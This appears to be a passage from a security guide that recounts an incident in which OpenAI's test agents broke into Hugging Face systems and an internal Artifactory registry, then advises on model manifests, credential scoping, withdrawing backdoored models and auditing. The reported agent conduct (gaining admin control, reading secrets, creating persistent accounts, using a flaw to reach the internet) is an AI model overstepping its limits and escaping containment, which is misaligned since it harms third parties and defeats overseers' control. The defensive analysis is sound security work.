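According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets. They also gained administrator-level control of a Kubernetes cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog analysis of both companies' accounts, adds that one secret the agents read contained 136 keys and that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 other operations.

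Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing which model had driven it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day, and publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible (ITPro, *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*). Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. OpenAI had by then given only seven bullet points, a contrast Forlini (2026) drew in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's technical report came out in August.

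At first Hugging Face said only that it had found no evidence that anyone had altered public models. By 27 July it had concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test, and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

This is probably right, since it fits what the agents were looking for and outside specialists helped with the investigation. But the agents had obtained write permissions, which *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly distinguishes from releasing an altered file. The investigators were also lucky to recover some of the agents' logs from an outside server. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, partly because staff struggled to tell real malware from test code the agents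 had left. It isn't clear whether an intruder with the same access could have poisoned a popular model, but customers should plan for that possibility.

The agents also had a simpler way to access individual publishers' accounts. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. A model change made with such a credential would look like an ordinary update from the publisher.

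### What customers could check for themselves

Suppose a customer downloaded a 140 GB model on 1 June and stored its manifest. After the breach, the customer could download the same commit again into quarantine and compare its hashes with those in the manifest. At 100 megabytes per second, this takes about 23 minutes, or roughly eight hours for 20 such models. The customer needs the stored manifest as well as the commit because an intruder who controls the hub's storage could return different files for the same commit.

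| Question after the breach | With manifests from before July | Without stored hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Are our servers running the files we approved? | Yes or no, by hashing them | No way to tell |
| Did the hub's copy change? | Yes or no, by downloading the same commit again | Only by finding a trustworthy older copy or a signature |
| Which models did we download during the intrusion? | The registry's records show this | File dates and network logs may help |
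| Was the model already malicious in June? | The hashes can't show this | No way to tell from the files alone |

Customers without manifests had to rely on Hugging Face's statement unless they could find an older copy or a signature. Having a registry also gave customers less reason to hurry, because their servers were running copies from before the breach and would have kept working if Hugging Face had gone offline.

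Hashes don't help with stolen access tokens. An intruder with a customer's token could see the customer's private models or publish under the customer's name. Hugging Face recommended that all users replace their tokens and review recent account activity.

### When the internal registry is the target

An internal registry can be attacked too. The agents in OpenAI's tests got software packages from an internal installation of Artifactory, a widely used program for running registries. Many workloads shared one credential for this installation, and on 26 June some agents used that credential and a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access. They then created a permanent account and installed plug-ins that could run commands.

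OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. The company took the registry offline on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents crashed it. It added restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents began using a different flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

This is a good reason to give each application its own credential for the model registry, with permission only to read the models it needs. New administrator accounts and plug-ins should trigger an alarm that someone outside the registry team investigates. The registry should have no general internet access, because the separate download machine can fetch everything the registry needs.

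### Withdrawing a model

If a researcher reports that the approved version of Privacy Filter contains a planted backdoor, the registry team should first mark the entry "withdrawn" and make the deployment check reject its hash. This takes minutes and blocks new deployments while people look for existing copies.

Servers keep cached copies of a model after operators delete it from the registry, so they also have to stop the running copies and remove the cached image from every server. Operators should keep one isolated copy as evidence.

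To find the remaining copies, staff can start with the deployment records and then search servers, storage folders, container images, backups and laptops. Hashing 40 terabytes at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 11 hours. Listing the files of exactly the right length first and hashing only those is much faster, since a file of any other length can't be identical. The search also has to look inside packed or compressed files, such as container images.

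A hash search won't find quantised or fine-tuned derivatives, so staff have to follow the `made_from` entries. If the support team quantised Privacy Filter and another team fine-tuned the quantised version, staff need to withdraw both copies unless tests specific to the problem show they are safe. An organisation that never recorded these links would have to ask every team whether it had made any derivatives.

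Staff don't need to replace credentials when they withdraw a model over a licence problem. If hostile code may have run, or if the model controlled an agent with access to secrets, they should replace every credential the machine or agent could reach. They should do this from a clean machine after stopping the model, so that it can't steal the new ones. Missing even one credential can be serious, since the single account that Trivy's maintainers missed led to the attack on LiteLLM. Hugging Face closed the vulnerable dataset functions, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution.

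The team can then restore the last approved version that doesn't have the same problem. It also needs that version's template, tokenizer and compatible engine, so the registry should keep these together and staff should practise the switch. If no safe version exists, the service has to stay off or work without the model. For the support team, this might mean redacting the emails by hand.

The log review should start from the day the organisation first loaded the withdrawn version, which may be months before anyone reported a problem. Reviewers look for unexpected connections, tool calls and answers. They also have to consider work the model has already done. Stopping Privacy Filter doesn't remove personal details it failed to redact, and withdrawing a programming model doesn't fix insecure code it wrote. The organisation should therefore keep logs for at least as long as a model can stay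 in use, plus the time it might take to discover a problem.

### Measures for an auditor

An auditor can test whether all this works with a few measurements. The results below are invented.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running models with a valid approval | Hash the models on the machines and look them up in the registry | 34 of 40 |
| Copies found in a search, and the time it took | Place harmless test copies and derivatives beforehand, then ask staff to find them all | 9 of 10 in four hours |
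| Forbidden models that deployment blocked | Try to start altered, expired and withdrawn models by every available route | 11 of 12 |
| Unexplained downloads from hubs | Compare network logs with the registry's records | 3 in a month |
| Overrides still active after their end date | Compare the override records with what is running | 2 of 7 |
| Time to restore an earlier version | Carry out a practice withdrawal | 50 minutes |

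The auditor has to get the list of running models from the machines. If the list comes from the registry, every model on it will have an approval, because the unapproved ones are missing. In the example, 85% of the models pass. Of the other six, three might have expired approvals, two might never have been reviewed, and one might have a different chat template. Each problem needs a different fix, so the auditor should report the reasons along with the percentage.

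A large organisation may have too many models to check them all. If one running model in ten has no approval, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of including no unapproved models. If one in a hundred has no approval, that chance is about 74%. Finding approvals for all 30 is decent evidence that at least 90% of the running models have them, but not that nearly all do. For critical systems it's better to check every model.

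The search time also means little without the number of copies found. Finding every copy in a day is better than stopping after ten minutes with half of them. Some test copies should be in places that are easy to miss, such as inside a container image or on a server that was switched off when the search began.

A low number of overrides can be misleading too. If an organisation has no overrides but its network logs show frequent downloads from hubs, people are probably avoiding the registry altogether.
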